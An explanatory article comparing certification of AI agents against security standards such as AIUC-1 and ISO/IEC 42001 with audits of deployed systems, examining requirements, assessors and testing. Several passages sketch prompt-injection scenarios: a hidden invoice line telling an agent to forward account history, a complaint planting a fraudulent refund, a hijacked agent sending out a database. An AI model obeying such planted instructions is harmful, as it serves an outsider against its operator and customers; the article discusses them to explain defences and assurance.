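# Certification against AI security standards and audits of deployed AI systems: what each can establish

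## What a certificate claims and what an audit claims

A security certificate for an AI agent is a written statement by an outside body that the agent met the requirements of a published standard when the body assessed it. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, often through tools, towards a goal someone has given it. In an audit of a deployed AI system, an independent examiner checks whether the controls work in one organisation's installation of such an agent.

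A buyer usually sees the certificate first. In May 2026 Fieldguide, a company that sells AI software to accounting and advisory firms, announced that its agents had been certified to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents owned by a private firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to Fieldguide (2026), the certification validates that the agents "operate safely in the high-stakes engagement environments" in which accountants work. An accounting firm deciding whether to buy can learn from this that someone other than Fieldguide checked the agents against a list of requirements and found that they met it. The firm still doesn't know whether the agents will be safe with its own client files, staff permissions and administrator's choice of settings.

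### Agents, guardrails and prompt injection

Like a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can give a wrong answer, but it can also issue refunds, run code or place orders. Schellman, which sells assessments against the AIUC-1 standard, was the first audit firm authorised to carry them out. Its article *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes a working cycle in which the agent splits its goal into subtasks, uses tools to act on each, evaluates the results and adjusts. The agent typically goes through hundreds of these cycles before a person sees any output, if a person sees it at all.

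A guardrail is a filter, rule or permission check around a model or agent that blocks or flags unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. A classifier that scans incoming messages for attacks will sometimes misjudge them, whereas a spending limit in the payment software applies regardless of what the model produces, unless someone raises the limit or creates a way round it.

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input or retrieved material that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. It works because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and has no fully reliable way to keep them apart. An emailed invoice, for example, might contain a line in white type on a white page telling the agent to forward the customer's account history to another address. The harm depends on the rest of the system, since an agent without an email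 tool could not carry out that instruction.

It helps to distinguish the agent from the deployed system, which is the agent as it runs for one organisation, with its model, prompts, tools, data, permissions, guardrails and human approvals. Two customers of the same supplier can run the same agent but differ greatly in how exposed they are to the same attack.

### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

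Certification is much older than AI, and its vocabulary is settled. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define the terms in *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to others, according to its *Conformity assessment* web page.

A standard here is a published document containing requirements. Conformity assessment means trying to demonstrate that a product, process, organisation or service meets specified requirements, and the attempt can fail. A "specified requirement" is a need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms, so both "the agent cannot issue a refund above a set amount" and "the supplier manages AI risks appropriately" qualify. An assessor can find conformity with either, and a buyer who sees only the certificate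 cannot tell whether the requirement was precise or vague.

The vocabulary sorts assessors by their relation to the thing they assess:

- A first party provides the thing or is itself the thing under assessment. A supplier testing its own agent is a first party.
- A second party has a user's interest in it. The obvious case is a purchaser, though ISO/IEC also counts consumer groups and some regulators.
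- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

An assessment by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control. ISO/IEC defines impartiality separately from independence, as objectivity about the outcome. An assessor outside the supplier's control can still have something to gain from a pass, so independence does not guarantee impartiality.

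Assessors can test, inspect or audit what they are assessing. In a test, they follow a procedure to determine one of its characteristics. They might give an agent 500 documents containing hidden instructions and count how often it follows them. In an inspection, they examine it and decide whether it meets the requirements, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. They might read an agent's permission settings. In an audit, they gather information and evaluate it objectively to determine how far requirements fixed in advance are met.

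Certification also requires someone to review the evidence, decide whether it demonstrates conformity, and issue a statement saying so. ISO/IEC calls this a declaration when the supplier issues the statement about its own product, and certification when a third party issues it. The statement's scope is the product, version, functions and conditions to which it applies. The issuer may keep the statement valid through surveillance, which is repeated assessment, and may suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC adds that the assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

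Accreditation is a separate body's recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, uses the European Union's legal definition, under which a national accreditation body does the accrediting. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, however, an accreditation body can also draw its authority from contracts, market acceptance or the owner of the certification scheme. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, and he treats this as a main difference from older schemes. A buyer therefore learns little from the term "accredited auditor" without knowing who accredited the auditor.

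Certification commonly includes an audit, so the two terms overlap. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, explains that an organisation can be audited by itself, its customers or an external body, and that only some third-party audits lead to certification. A certificate and a deployment audit differ in what is examined and what the examiner asks about it.

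### Certified company, certified product, test report

Suppliers use the word "certified" of at least two different things, and sometimes stretch it over a third.

A certificate can concern a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes by which an organisation runs some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main standard of this kind for AI. BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026) announces one such certificate, which the British standards body awarded to a defence AI company after auditing its governance of AI. A buyer may reasonably infer that the company handles AI risk in an orderly way, but the inference does not extend to any particular product. ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the global association of accreditation bodies, made this point about ISO 9001, the widely used quality-management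 standard. Their *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* explains that the standard sets requirements for an organisation's management system, not its products, and that a certificate does not imply that the product itself is certified. ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification* dates the joint statement to July 2009 and adds that the IAF merged into a new body, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, in 2026. The same reasoning should apply to ISO/IEC 42001, since it is also a management-system standard.

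A product certificate applies to the products it names. The automation company UiPath's AIUC-1 certification covered Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot, according to IT Brief UK, which also quotes AIUC's co-founder as saying that the products went through more than 2,000 technical evaluations. A customer using another UiPath product can't draw any direct conclusions from that certificate. Even for the named products, the description may be too broad. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the assessment covered. He warns that if the scope reads only "the agent", it usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

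A test report makes a narrower claim than a certificate. It records what happened when the tester followed a procedure, for instance that 12 of 400 injection attempts succeeded. A table in a course from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong shows the convention that testing and inspection produce a report and may be done by a first, second or third party, while certification produces a certificate, which only a third party may grant. The report can be more useful for a security decision, because a bank and a bookshop can reach different conclusions from the same figure of 12 in 400. With a certificate, someone else has already chosen the pass mark, and the buyer may never see the score.

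Buyers need evidence about a supplier's processes as well as its product, because neither kind can replace the other. Management-system certificates are therefore useful even when product tests are available. CEN-CENELEC recounts that under the EU's former medical-device directives, the designated assessors expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment, even where the law offered a route through product checks. They expected this because nobody can test software exhaustively, so assurance has to come partly from how the manufacturer develops the software and monitors it after release. The argument applies at least as strongly to agents, which take open-ended language as input.

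### What a deployment audit adds

A deployment audit is an independent examination of whether the controls on a deployed system are suitably designed and have worked. For example, a retailer that uses an AI agent to issue refunds might require a supervisor to approve any refund above $200. To assess the design of this control, an auditor asks whether $200 is a sensible threshold and whether the software applies the rule at a point the agent cannot bypass. To assess its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it worked over a period, the auditor pulls the refund records for the past six months and checks that each payment above $200 has an approval. The supplier's certificate might establish that the product can enforce such a threshold, but it would not normally show what threshold the retailer chose or whether a manager switched it off during the December rush.

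AIUC itself distinguishes between the two kinds of evidence. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, consulted on sound practices for financial institutions' use of AI. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted on 22 July, urged the Board not to treat "certification" as a synonym for assurance. According to AIUC, certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria, while deployment-specific assurance evaluates whether the controls for a defined use case, in its own operating environment, are suitably designed and, where relevant, operating effectively. Neither guarantees safety or relieves the institution of responsibility. AIUC also proposed wording under which provider-level certifications may inform a buyer's checks but "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use case has the right configuration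 and controls.

AIUC owns the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. Its response discloses a commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance, and the company says it kept its recommendations vendor-neutral for that reason. A firm that sells certificates has no obvious motive to say that they are insufficient, though it could gain if institutions bought more outside assurance of every kind. The distinction does not depend on AIUC's word, because it follows from the ISO/IEC definitions, in which a certifier attests only to specified requirements within a stated scope.

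The distinction is less sharp in practice than AIUC's wording suggests. Schellman describes AIUC-1 as evaluating "specific agent deployments", with tests of how the system performs in production, and AIUC says that its scheme combines evidence about controls with technical evaluation. The ISO/IEC vocabulary does not rule out certifying a single installation. If a bank built an agent for its own use and had that installation certified, with evidence that the controls had worked over time, the certificate would cover much of what a deployment audit covers. The two diverge when a supplier obtains one certificate for a product that many customers then configure for themselves, as Fieldguide's customers do.

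A deployment audit does not have to come from a third party. AIUC asks that the auditor be competent and independent of the people who develop and operate the system, so a bank's internal audit department can qualify. An internal audit may be enough for the bank's board, but an outsider relying on it would want to know who the auditor reports to.

### From the standard to the running system

A buyer has to accept four claims to conclude from a supplier's certificate that the agent's controls will hold against attackers in the buyer's own organisation.

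1. *The standard names the right requirements.* If it contains nothing about instructions hidden in retrieved documents, an agent can conform perfectly and remain open to them.
2. *The assessor checks them properly.* An assessor might accept a written policy where the requirement calls for a working control, or might lack the skill to tell whether the control works. Accreditation is meant to support this link, to the extent that the accrediting body is itself competent and impartial.
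3. *The tests represent real attacks.* An agent that withstands a fixed collection of known injection texts may still fail against someone who keeps rewriting the text until a version succeeds.
4. *The running system matches the one assessed.* The buyer may use another model version, connect more tools or grant wider permissions than the assessor saw.

The conclusion needs all four links to hold. To use invented figures, a buyer who is 90% confident in each link, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 66% confident that all four hold (0.9⁴). The links are surely correlated, since a carelessly run scheme is likely to fail in several places, but moderate doubts about each link still add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. If a link fails, the certificate no longer gives a good reason to think the agent is secure, though this does not show that the agent is insecure.

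A deployment audit largely avoids the fourth inference, because the auditor starts from the running system. It still depends on sensible criteria, a capable auditor and, if the auditor uses attack tests, on those tests being realistic. Its findings can also go out of date when the system changes. AIUC defines a material change, in essence, as one that could alter a system's risk, the effectiveness of its controls or the conclusion of an earlier assessment. Its examples include a new model version, an edited system prompt, an added tool and a different approval threshold. The supplier and the customer can each make some of these changes without the other knowing.

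## What the published AI security standards require

Nearly every clause in the published AI security standards requires a company to have a process, a control, a test or a measured result. Conformity proves something different in each case, but a certificate rarely shows which of these it was based on.

### Four kinds of requirement

| Kind | An example about prompt injection | What conformity proves |
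|---|---|---|
| Process requirement | The company must assess injection risks every year and name someone to manage them | People in the company follow a procedure, which may lead them to good protections or poor ones |
| Control requirement | The agent must have a filter that screens incoming text | The filter existed and was switched on when the assessor looked |
| Test requirement | An outside tester must attack the agent every three months | Someone ran the attacks and recorded the results, which may be bad |
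| Result requirement | No more than 1% of a defined set of attacks may succeed | The agent reached that level against those attacks at that time |

A result requirement gives the most direct evidence about security but isn't sufficient on its own. A company with no process for managing changes could reach the 1% level in March and ship a much weaker version in April. The figure also means little until someone specifies which attacks count, how many attempts the tester makes and what counts as a success.

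Confirming that a required control is in place proves more for some controls than for others. If the payment software caps refunds and the agent has no other route to the money, a buyer who confirms the cap knows most of what there is to know about large fraudulent refunds. But a buyer who confirms that a text filter is switched on still doesn't know whether it misses 1% of attacks or 60%.

Some clauses fall between requiring a test and requiring a result. They require the company to set a pass mark but let it choose the number. Conformity then proves that the company met its own pass mark, so a buyer can't learn anything from conformity without seeing that number.

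### Management-system and baseline standards

Accredited bodies certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 that consists almost entirely of process requirements. For example, an organisation has to assess its AI risks and audit its own management system at planned intervals. An annex lists controls that the organisation must either adopt or give a reason for leaving out. One control requires the organisation to define and document verification and validation measures for an AI system and to specify criteria for their use, but the standard doesn't supply those criteria.

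The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, has a more detailed catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix. Much of the checking in the auditors' guidelines for version 1.1 concerns process. One control in *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* requires a company to define and implement an audit management process, from planning to remediation schedules and reports. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the audit charter explicitly includes AI functions. The companion document, *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, has the auditor confirm that policies on model assurance exist, are under version control and have formal sign-off from the leadership. A company could pass all of these checks even if its agent obeyed any instruction it found in an email.

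The matrix also covers testing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* describes annual assessments by people with AI expertise who are independent of the teams that build and run the system. The assessors should use adversarial testing "where applicable", but people could disagree about when that is.

STAR for AI is the Alliance's assurance programme based on the matrix. When it launched in 2025, it had a level for self-assessment and a higher level based on third-party certification to ISO/IEC 42001. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a self-assessment entry is a supplier's declaration, so a buyer needs to check which level a STAR entry is at.

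ETSI EN 304 223 deals more directly with the security of AI models and systems. ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued these baseline requirements as a technical specification in 2025 and later made them a full European Standard. They cover a system's life from design to disposal. Two provisions matter especially for agents. The first, a control requirement, limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires. The second, a test requirement, obliges developers to make sure that the systems they release have been tested as part of a security assessment. Neither provision sets a passing score. The standard doesn't set up a certification scheme, so a buyer who sees a claim of conformity should ask who assessed it and under what rules.

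CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard prEN 18282, whose main title is *Artificial intelligence*, may go further. CEN, one of the European standards organisations, sent the draft to its members for comment on 7 May 2026, and publication is forecast for 12 January 2027. Until it is published, there is no finished standard to certify against, and the draft carries a warning that nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. The online shop iTeh nonetheless displays a "Get Certified" panel next to the draft, with sponsored listings for certification firms.

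The draft is meant to support the cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems. It covers attacks such as tampering with training data and extracting confidential information, and measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. Its definitions separate direct prompt injection, where the attacker addresses the system, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in material the system later processes. The testing chapter has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and "acceptance criteria".

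That last clause makes prEN 18282 the most likely of these documents to contain result requirements, but a heading alone doesn't show who chooses the criteria. The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but it also makes every measure depend on the system's circumstances and risks. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure if it can justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility suggests that providers will set many of the pass levels themselves. CEN-CENELEC also states as a principle that the measures don't guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

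The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance that people often mention alongside these standards. Zeltser notes that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no direct certification path, and he classes its Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), released in draft in 2025, as risk-management guidance. NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks that helps in planning tests but doesn't set product requirements. NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and AIUC cites a version of its web page updated on 20 April 2026. A supplier can truthfully claim to follow NIST's guidance, but nothing in these documents would support a claim that its agent is "NIST certified".

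### How to read AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the only one of these standards written specifically for AI agents, and companies can have named agents certified against it. In November 2026 the accounting firm Sensiba announced that it had become one of only a few fully accredited assessors (Sensiba, 2026). It also reports that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has begun collaborating with AIUC.

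The release of 15 July 2026 contains 53 numbered requirements, two of which AIUC has retired. Seven of the remaining 51 explicitly require testing. The other 44 require the company to have a policy, plan, record or safeguard.

Each AIUC-1 requirement has a short statement followed by a list of controls, which AIUC divides into "shoulds" and "mays". Formal standards usually use "shall" for an obligation and "should" for a recommendation, but in AIUC-1 "should" appears to mark what the assessor expects to find. A copy of AIUC's registry from April 2026, myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering*, labels the "should" control core and the "may" controls supplemental.

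The requirements themselves are either mandatory or optional, and some apply only to agents with certain capabilities. A "should" control under an optional requirement therefore applies only if the company has selected that requirement, and a "may" control is optional even under a mandatory requirement. AIUC's optional requirements include a system for flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007) and mechanisms for real-time feedback and intervention, such as a way for users to pause or stop the system (C009). A certified agent may lack either or both, though a buyer might well assume it has them.

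### What AIUC-1 requires against attacks

Under requirement B001, on adversarial testing, the company should draw up a taxonomy of attacks and test against it at least quarterly, using methods such as red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker), prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls. It should also keep secure records and have a process for acting on the findings, for example by assigning each problem an owner and a deadline. The title of B001 refers to third-party testing, but neither the statement nor the controls mention a third party. However, AIUC describes B001 elsewhere as external evaluation, and it runs technical tests itself as part of certification. Conformity with the text shows that the company has a testing programme and a process for acting on the findings. The text doesn't require the agent to withstand any particular share of the attacks.

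B005 requires real-time filtering of inputs. Its one "should" control is to integrate automated moderation tools that screen inputs before they reach the model. In the April registry copy, B005 is optional and comes up for review every 12 months, and the typical evidence is a screenshot of the filter's configuration. A "may" control covers evaluating the filter's performance, including how often it lets bad inputs through or blocks good ones. So a company could choose B005, show a correctly configured filter and never measure whether it works.

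The kind of filter matters too. One of the example tools on myctrl.tools is OpenAI's Moderation API, which is built to detect harmful content such as hate speech and threats. A polite line in an invoice asking the agent to forward a customer's file contains no such content. The registry copy also directs the assessor to the filtering logic for *user* input, but the agent may open the invoice by itself. Another requirement, B002, calls for monitoring prompt injection attempts, but detection before the model processes the text is again only a "may" control.

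B006 and D003 limit what the agent can do if an attack gets through. Under B006, the company should technically restrict the agent to its authorised scope, for example to approved services and MCP servers, and monitor for actions that exceed the agent's limits. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Under D003, the company should restrict tool calls to approved functions, check each call's parameters before execution, enforce rate limits and transaction caps, and log what happens.

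These are the most reassuring clauses in AIUC-1 for a buyer worried about injection, because the restrictions can hold even when an injection has manipulated the model. But they don't prevent misuse of the agent's legitimate access. The obvious safeguard against that is human approval for sensitive operations, which is only a "may" control under D003. Several of the stronger protections under B006 are also "may" controls, including isolated environments for running code and a check of each tool call against policy before it runs.

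D004 requires the company to appoint expert third parties to test tool calls at least every three months. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of the registry entry from April, lists the requirement as mandatory, under agents with the capability "automation". The testers look for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. The company should keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence, the results and any remedial action. The scope and methods of the tests follow from a risk taxonomy, which the company writes itself under another requirement (C001). If the company overlooks a type of attack, D004 provides no separate list for the testers to use.

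None of the 51 requirements or their controls sets a numerical level of security that an agent must reach. Apart from intervals for tests and reviews, the only figure that looks like a threshold is in E004, which covers accountability for changes. It lists a shift of 10% in either direction in an agent's performance on evaluations as an example of a change that needs approval. An agent whose resistance to attacks fell from 50% to 45% would fit that example, but one that had always resisted 45% would not. The text mentions several other thresholds, such as the confidence level at which a filter blocks an input, which the company sets itself.

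AIUC may apply its own passing threshold when it reviews test results before issuing a certificate. This threshold would be part of the certification procedure, so a buyer could not find it by reading the requirements.

### Controls or scores

AIUC-1 could have set pass levels, but there are good reasons to require controls instead. An auditor can check a configuration file to see whether an agent may call only approved functions, and two competent auditors should reach the same answer. They would find it harder to agree on a robustness score, because it depends on which attacks they choose and how they judge a partial success.

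Required controls also suit a wider range of products than a single maximum failure rate would. A requirement to cap transactions suits both an agent that issues refunds and one that buys advertising, though the right cap differs. The same maximum failure rate would hardly suit both a bank and a bookshop. AIUC leaves the institution using the agent, not the assessor or the supplier, to decide how much risk is acceptable. A published pass mark would also give suppliers a reason to tune their agents to the test.

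The claim that controls make products comparable by giving every buyer the same list is weaker, because the list for a given agent depends on its capabilities and on the optional requirements its supplier selected. Most of the detail in the controls also consists of examples, so a commercial moderation service and a handful of home-made filtering rules could both satisfy B005. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one.

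Some requirements are easy to check only because the evidence is easy to produce. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society. The two requirements on misuse for cyberattacks and for weapons of mass destruction (F001 and F002) support his warning, since their only "should" control is to provide test results from the developer of the underlying model. A company that builds an agent can therefore conform by passing on those results, without testing what its own prompts and tools have added.

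The more serious objection is that an agent can meet every relevant control and still be easy to subvert. A hypothetical retail agent may issue refunds of up to $200. It has a moderation filter (B005), can call only the refund and order-lookup tools (B006), and is subject to a cap and a rate limit (D003). An attacker sends a complaint with a hidden instruction to treat the order as undelivered and refund it. The text contains nothing a moderation filter would block, the refund tool is approved, the order is real, and the $180 refund is under the cap. Every control works as designed, and the attacker gets the money. Even if the quarterly tests (B001 and D004) had already shown that this trick worked in 30 of 100 attempts, the supplier could meet what those two requirements say about results by recording the finding, assigning an owner and setting a deadline.

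The controls do help in this case. The attacker can't take $20,000 at once or read the payroll, and the logs should let the retailer trace the loss. A buyer may reasonably conclude that conformity limits the damage from a successful attack, but can't infer from it how often attacks succeed.

AIUC seems to accept that a decision about deployment needs more than evidence that controls are in place. Its response to the Financial Stability Board describes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The configuration, transaction limits and tool-call records required by D003 show that the controls are in place, and the D004 test provides independent evidence. AIUC adds a report of the acceptance criteria, the findings, any retest and the remaining risk, which AIUC-1 itself leaves open.

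AIUC-1 could require each supplier to set an acceptance criterion before testing and to show buyers both the criterion and the result. This would be more workable than a single pass mark for all agents. Currently, under B003, companies should limit the release of technical information, including performance metrics, and policies for sharing documentation with outsiders are only a "may" control under E017. Some secrecy is useful, because a published list of successful attacks would help future attackers. But a supplier can give a serious customer its failure rates under a confidentiality agreement, and without them the customer can't judge whether the agent is good enough.

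### Quarterly revisions

AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, which is very fast for a standard. It will have had two or three releases between the opening of comments on prEN 18282 in May 2026 and that draft's forecast publication in January 2027.

Attacks on agents change quickly enough to justify some haste in revising a standard. The "may" controls in the July release include monitoring MCP tool definitions for unauthorised changes after approval and scanning an agent's configuration files for injected instructions. MCP appeared only in November 2024, so a standard revised every five years could easily omit it. Even with frequent revision, some clauses can be out of date. B001 still gives NIST's 2023 taxonomy of attacks as its example, although AIUC cites the March 2025 edition among the sources for its own response.

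The text of AIUC-1 changes slightly every few months, but full audits are annual, so two suppliers can both hold valid certificates after assessment against releases most of a year apart. Some revisions make little difference to a buyer. The main control for input filtering, for example, reads the same in the April registry copy and the July release. But in the first quarter of 2026, AIUC merged the requirement to share transparency reports (E014) into the one on system transparency (E017), which it now describes as optional. Someone comparing certificates from before and after this change would need the changelog to work out whether the newer one required less of the supplier.

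AIUC reduces the problem by putting new protections in the "may" list first, as it did with the MCP controls. Suppliers learn what AIUC thinks they ought to do, and older certificates stay roughly comparable with newer ones. But a supplier can ignore such a control and remain certified until AIUC promotes it to a "should".

prEN 18282 will presumably keep the same wording for years, but it is still flexible because it allows alternative measures. Two providers could therefore conform to the same text with quite different protections. Buyers would then have to compare the providers' justifications for their measures instead of comparing releases of the standard.

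AIUC recommends that financial institutions' assurance records include the version of the criteria used for each assessment. If a supplier's certificate also included the version, along with the optional requirements selected, a buyer could look up what the assessor had to check. A buyer can't do this with a certificate that reads only "Certified to AIUC-1", with no release date.

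## How certification is carried out, and who controls the assessor

A buyer who knows which release of a standard applied still doesn't know how thoroughly the assessor checked, or whether the assessor would have lost a customer by reporting a failure. Both depend on the certification procedure.

AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and the UK's Cyber Resilience Testing divide the work of assessment differently. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cyber security, set up Cyber Resilience Testing for products that connect to the internet or other public networks. The testing produces a graded report rather than a certificate.

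| Step | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Cyber Resilience Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to assess | Supplier picks the agent | Company proposes which parts of its work to cover | Supplier submits a version of a product |
| Gathering evidence | An auditor accredited by AIUC | The certification body's auditors, in two stages | A laboratory approved by the NCSC |
| Technical tests | AIUC | Usually the company, with auditors checking that it tested | Often the supplier, with the laboratory checking its tests |
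| Decision | AIUC | Staff of the certification body who did not do the audit | No overall decision; the laboratory grades each claim |
| Afterwards | Tests every quarter, audit every year | Audit at least every year, renewal after three years | New assessment for a later version |

The ISO/IEC 42001 column is based on two standards that apply to certification bodies, not to the companies they certify. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for auditing all kinds of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI, including what auditors must know and how much time they must spend.

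### Scope and evidence

In all three schemes the supplier decides what to submit for assessment. A supplier with one agent that reads order histories and another that issues refunds could submit only the order-history agent and then advertise itself as "AIUC-1 certified". A company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification can limit its management system to one division. A narrow scope is acceptable as long as the buyer can see what it covers.

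An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, confirm the scope and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to find out whether the company does what its documents describe. If the documents included a procedure for approving changes to AI models, the auditors would pick some actual changes and look for the approvals.

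It matters whether the auditor or the company chooses which records are examined. Suppose a company made 400 changes last year and 20 of them lacked approval. An auditor who examines 25 changes chosen at random will miss all 20 unapproved ones about 27% of the time. If the company chooses the 25, the auditor may never see an unapproved change.

In AIUC-1, an audit firm collects the evidence and writes the report. Schellman (2026), announcing its appointment as the first such firm, also lists "certification guidance" among its tasks. This may only mean explaining the process to customers, but a buyer could reasonably ask whether it includes advice on meeting the requirements. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certification body to consult on the management systems it certifies, because an auditor who has advised a company how to meet a requirement would be judging its own advice.

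The NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) sets out the criteria for the British scheme. Each principle describes an ideal, such as protecting the environment where developers build the software, and breaks down into claims that a supplier can support with evidence. The evidence may be documents, interviews, or test plans and results. Suppliers can reuse evidence from an earlier assessment of their development practices, which saves money but means some of the evidence may be older than the report. The NCSC also allows suppliers to assess themselves, so a buyer needs to check that an approved laboratory did the work.

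### Tests and failures

AIUC runs the technical tests for AIUC-1 itself. According to Schellman, these involve thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents, with new tests every quarter. Neither of the other two schemes requires the assessor to do anything similar. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that the company has a sensible way of testing its AI systems and follows it, but wouldn't normally attack an agent.

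Cyber Resilience Testing does not guarantee as much direct testing as its name suggests. Infinum's *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities* describes the laboratory's work as independently testing how well a product resists attacks through its public interfaces, but the NCSC's criteria also allow a laboratory to accept the supplier's own test results as evidence after auditing them. Both kinds of work can lead to the same grade, so a buyer who cares about the difference has to check the report to see what the assessors did.

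Tests can give misleading results even when the tester is honest and competent. The supplier might give the tester a copy of the agent with stricter filters than customers get, perhaps only because its engineers set up the test copy with special care. The tester can guard against this by recording the configuration and comparing it with a customer's.

When an agent fails, the supplier normally gets a chance to fix it. This is one of the most useful parts of certification, since a buyer would rather have a repaired agent than a record of its faults. But the supplier may block only the text that got through, without fixing the underlying weakness. Retesting would reveal this only if it used new attacks of the same type rather than the original ones.

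Repeated attempts also help weak agents pass by luck. If an agent has a 30% chance of passing a round of tests and the supplier can try three times, the agent has about a 66% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.7³). A certificate that gave the number of rounds would let the buyer allow for this.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors classify each nonconformity, or failure to meet a requirement, as major or minor. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and the certification body must verify that the company has corrected it before issuing a certificate. For a minor one, the certification body need only accept the company's plan for correcting it, so a company can be certified before it has fixed every known fault.

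### The decision and what follows it

An auditor who has spent two weeks with a company's staff may find it awkward to fail them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore requires the certification body to leave the certification decision to people who took no part in the audit. These people still work for the certification body, which wants to keep the customer, so the rule deals with personal awkwardness better than with commercial pressure.

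AIUC-1 separates the auditor from the certification decision more completely, because the auditor and AIUC are different companies. AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the assessment materials. But those materials include the results of AIUC's own tests, and no outside body reviews them after AIUC does.

In Cyber Resilience Testing, the laboratory reports a grade for each claim, and the buyer decides whether the product is good enough. If the evidence does not fully support a claim, the assessor explains what this means for the principle behind the claim, usually by describing it as a risk.

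Buyers like simple answers, and suppliers like to give them. Becrypt (2026), a British security company, announced that its operating system had been "successfully evaluated" through Cyber Resilience Testing. The scheme has no pass mark, so the phrase can only mean that the evaluation took place or that Becrypt was happy with the outcome. The same announcement explains that the NCSC did not intend its assurance to be a binary indicator of security quality, but many readers will remember only the headline.

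The assessor has to keep checking after certification. AIUC's quarterly tests should catch a decline in an agent's resistance to attack much sooner than an annual audit would. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. ISO/IEC 42001 certification bodies carry out surveillance audits at least once a year. These usually cover part of the management system, and the bodies do a fuller audit when the certificate comes up for renewal.

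Surveillance achieves little if the certifier won't act on bad results. Suspending a certificate upsets a paying customer and may also embarrass the certifier, who vouched for the product a few months earlier. A public list of suspended and withdrawn certificates, with reasons, would let buyers see whether a certifier ever takes these steps.

### The FIOR assessment

In November 2026 the British company FIOR announced that NCC Group, one of the NCSC's approved laboratories, had assessed its AI Gateway. The case shows how different the claim that a security product is secure can be from the claim that it works.

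The gateway sits between a company's agents and the systems they use. It gives each agent a digital certificate tied to the hardware the agent runs on, so that the company can tell which agent is acting. It checks each agent's requests against the company's policy and lists of approved models and tools, and blocks any request they don't allow. The policy can combine 45 or more kinds of constraint, such as limits on scope, rate and time. The company can revoke a compromised agent's identity on all its gateways at once.

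NCC Group graded 72 claims about version 26.2 as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. It found no unmet claims, made no assumptions and doubted one claim, which leaves 71 met. The doubt arose because FIOR had not satisfied the assessors that people with disabilities could securely install, use and maintain the gateway. They recommended that FIOR complete its testing against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. Accessibility affects security as well as fairness, because an administrator who can't read a warning may leave the product badly configured.

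FIOR's chief executive, David Williams, said that the process took under six months and that he wanted to give customers an objective basis for evaluating the product. The assessment gives them a basis for judging whether the gateway can protect itself, but not how well it performs its intended function of stopping agents from doing things they shouldn't. The NCSC explicitly excludes from Cyber Resilience Testing how well a product performs its intended function, "security or otherwise".

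Two attacks illustrate the difference. In one, a criminal tries to log in to the gateway as an administrator, using a default password. The NCSC's criteria address this attack by including claims that the product has no default passwords and that privileged users must pass more than one check to log in. In the other, an agent hijacked by a prompt injection asks to send a customer database to an unapproved address. The gateway is meant to block the request. NCC Group's assessment did not cover whether it does so reliably, or whether a cleverly worded request could get past the policy check, because those questions concern the gateway's function.

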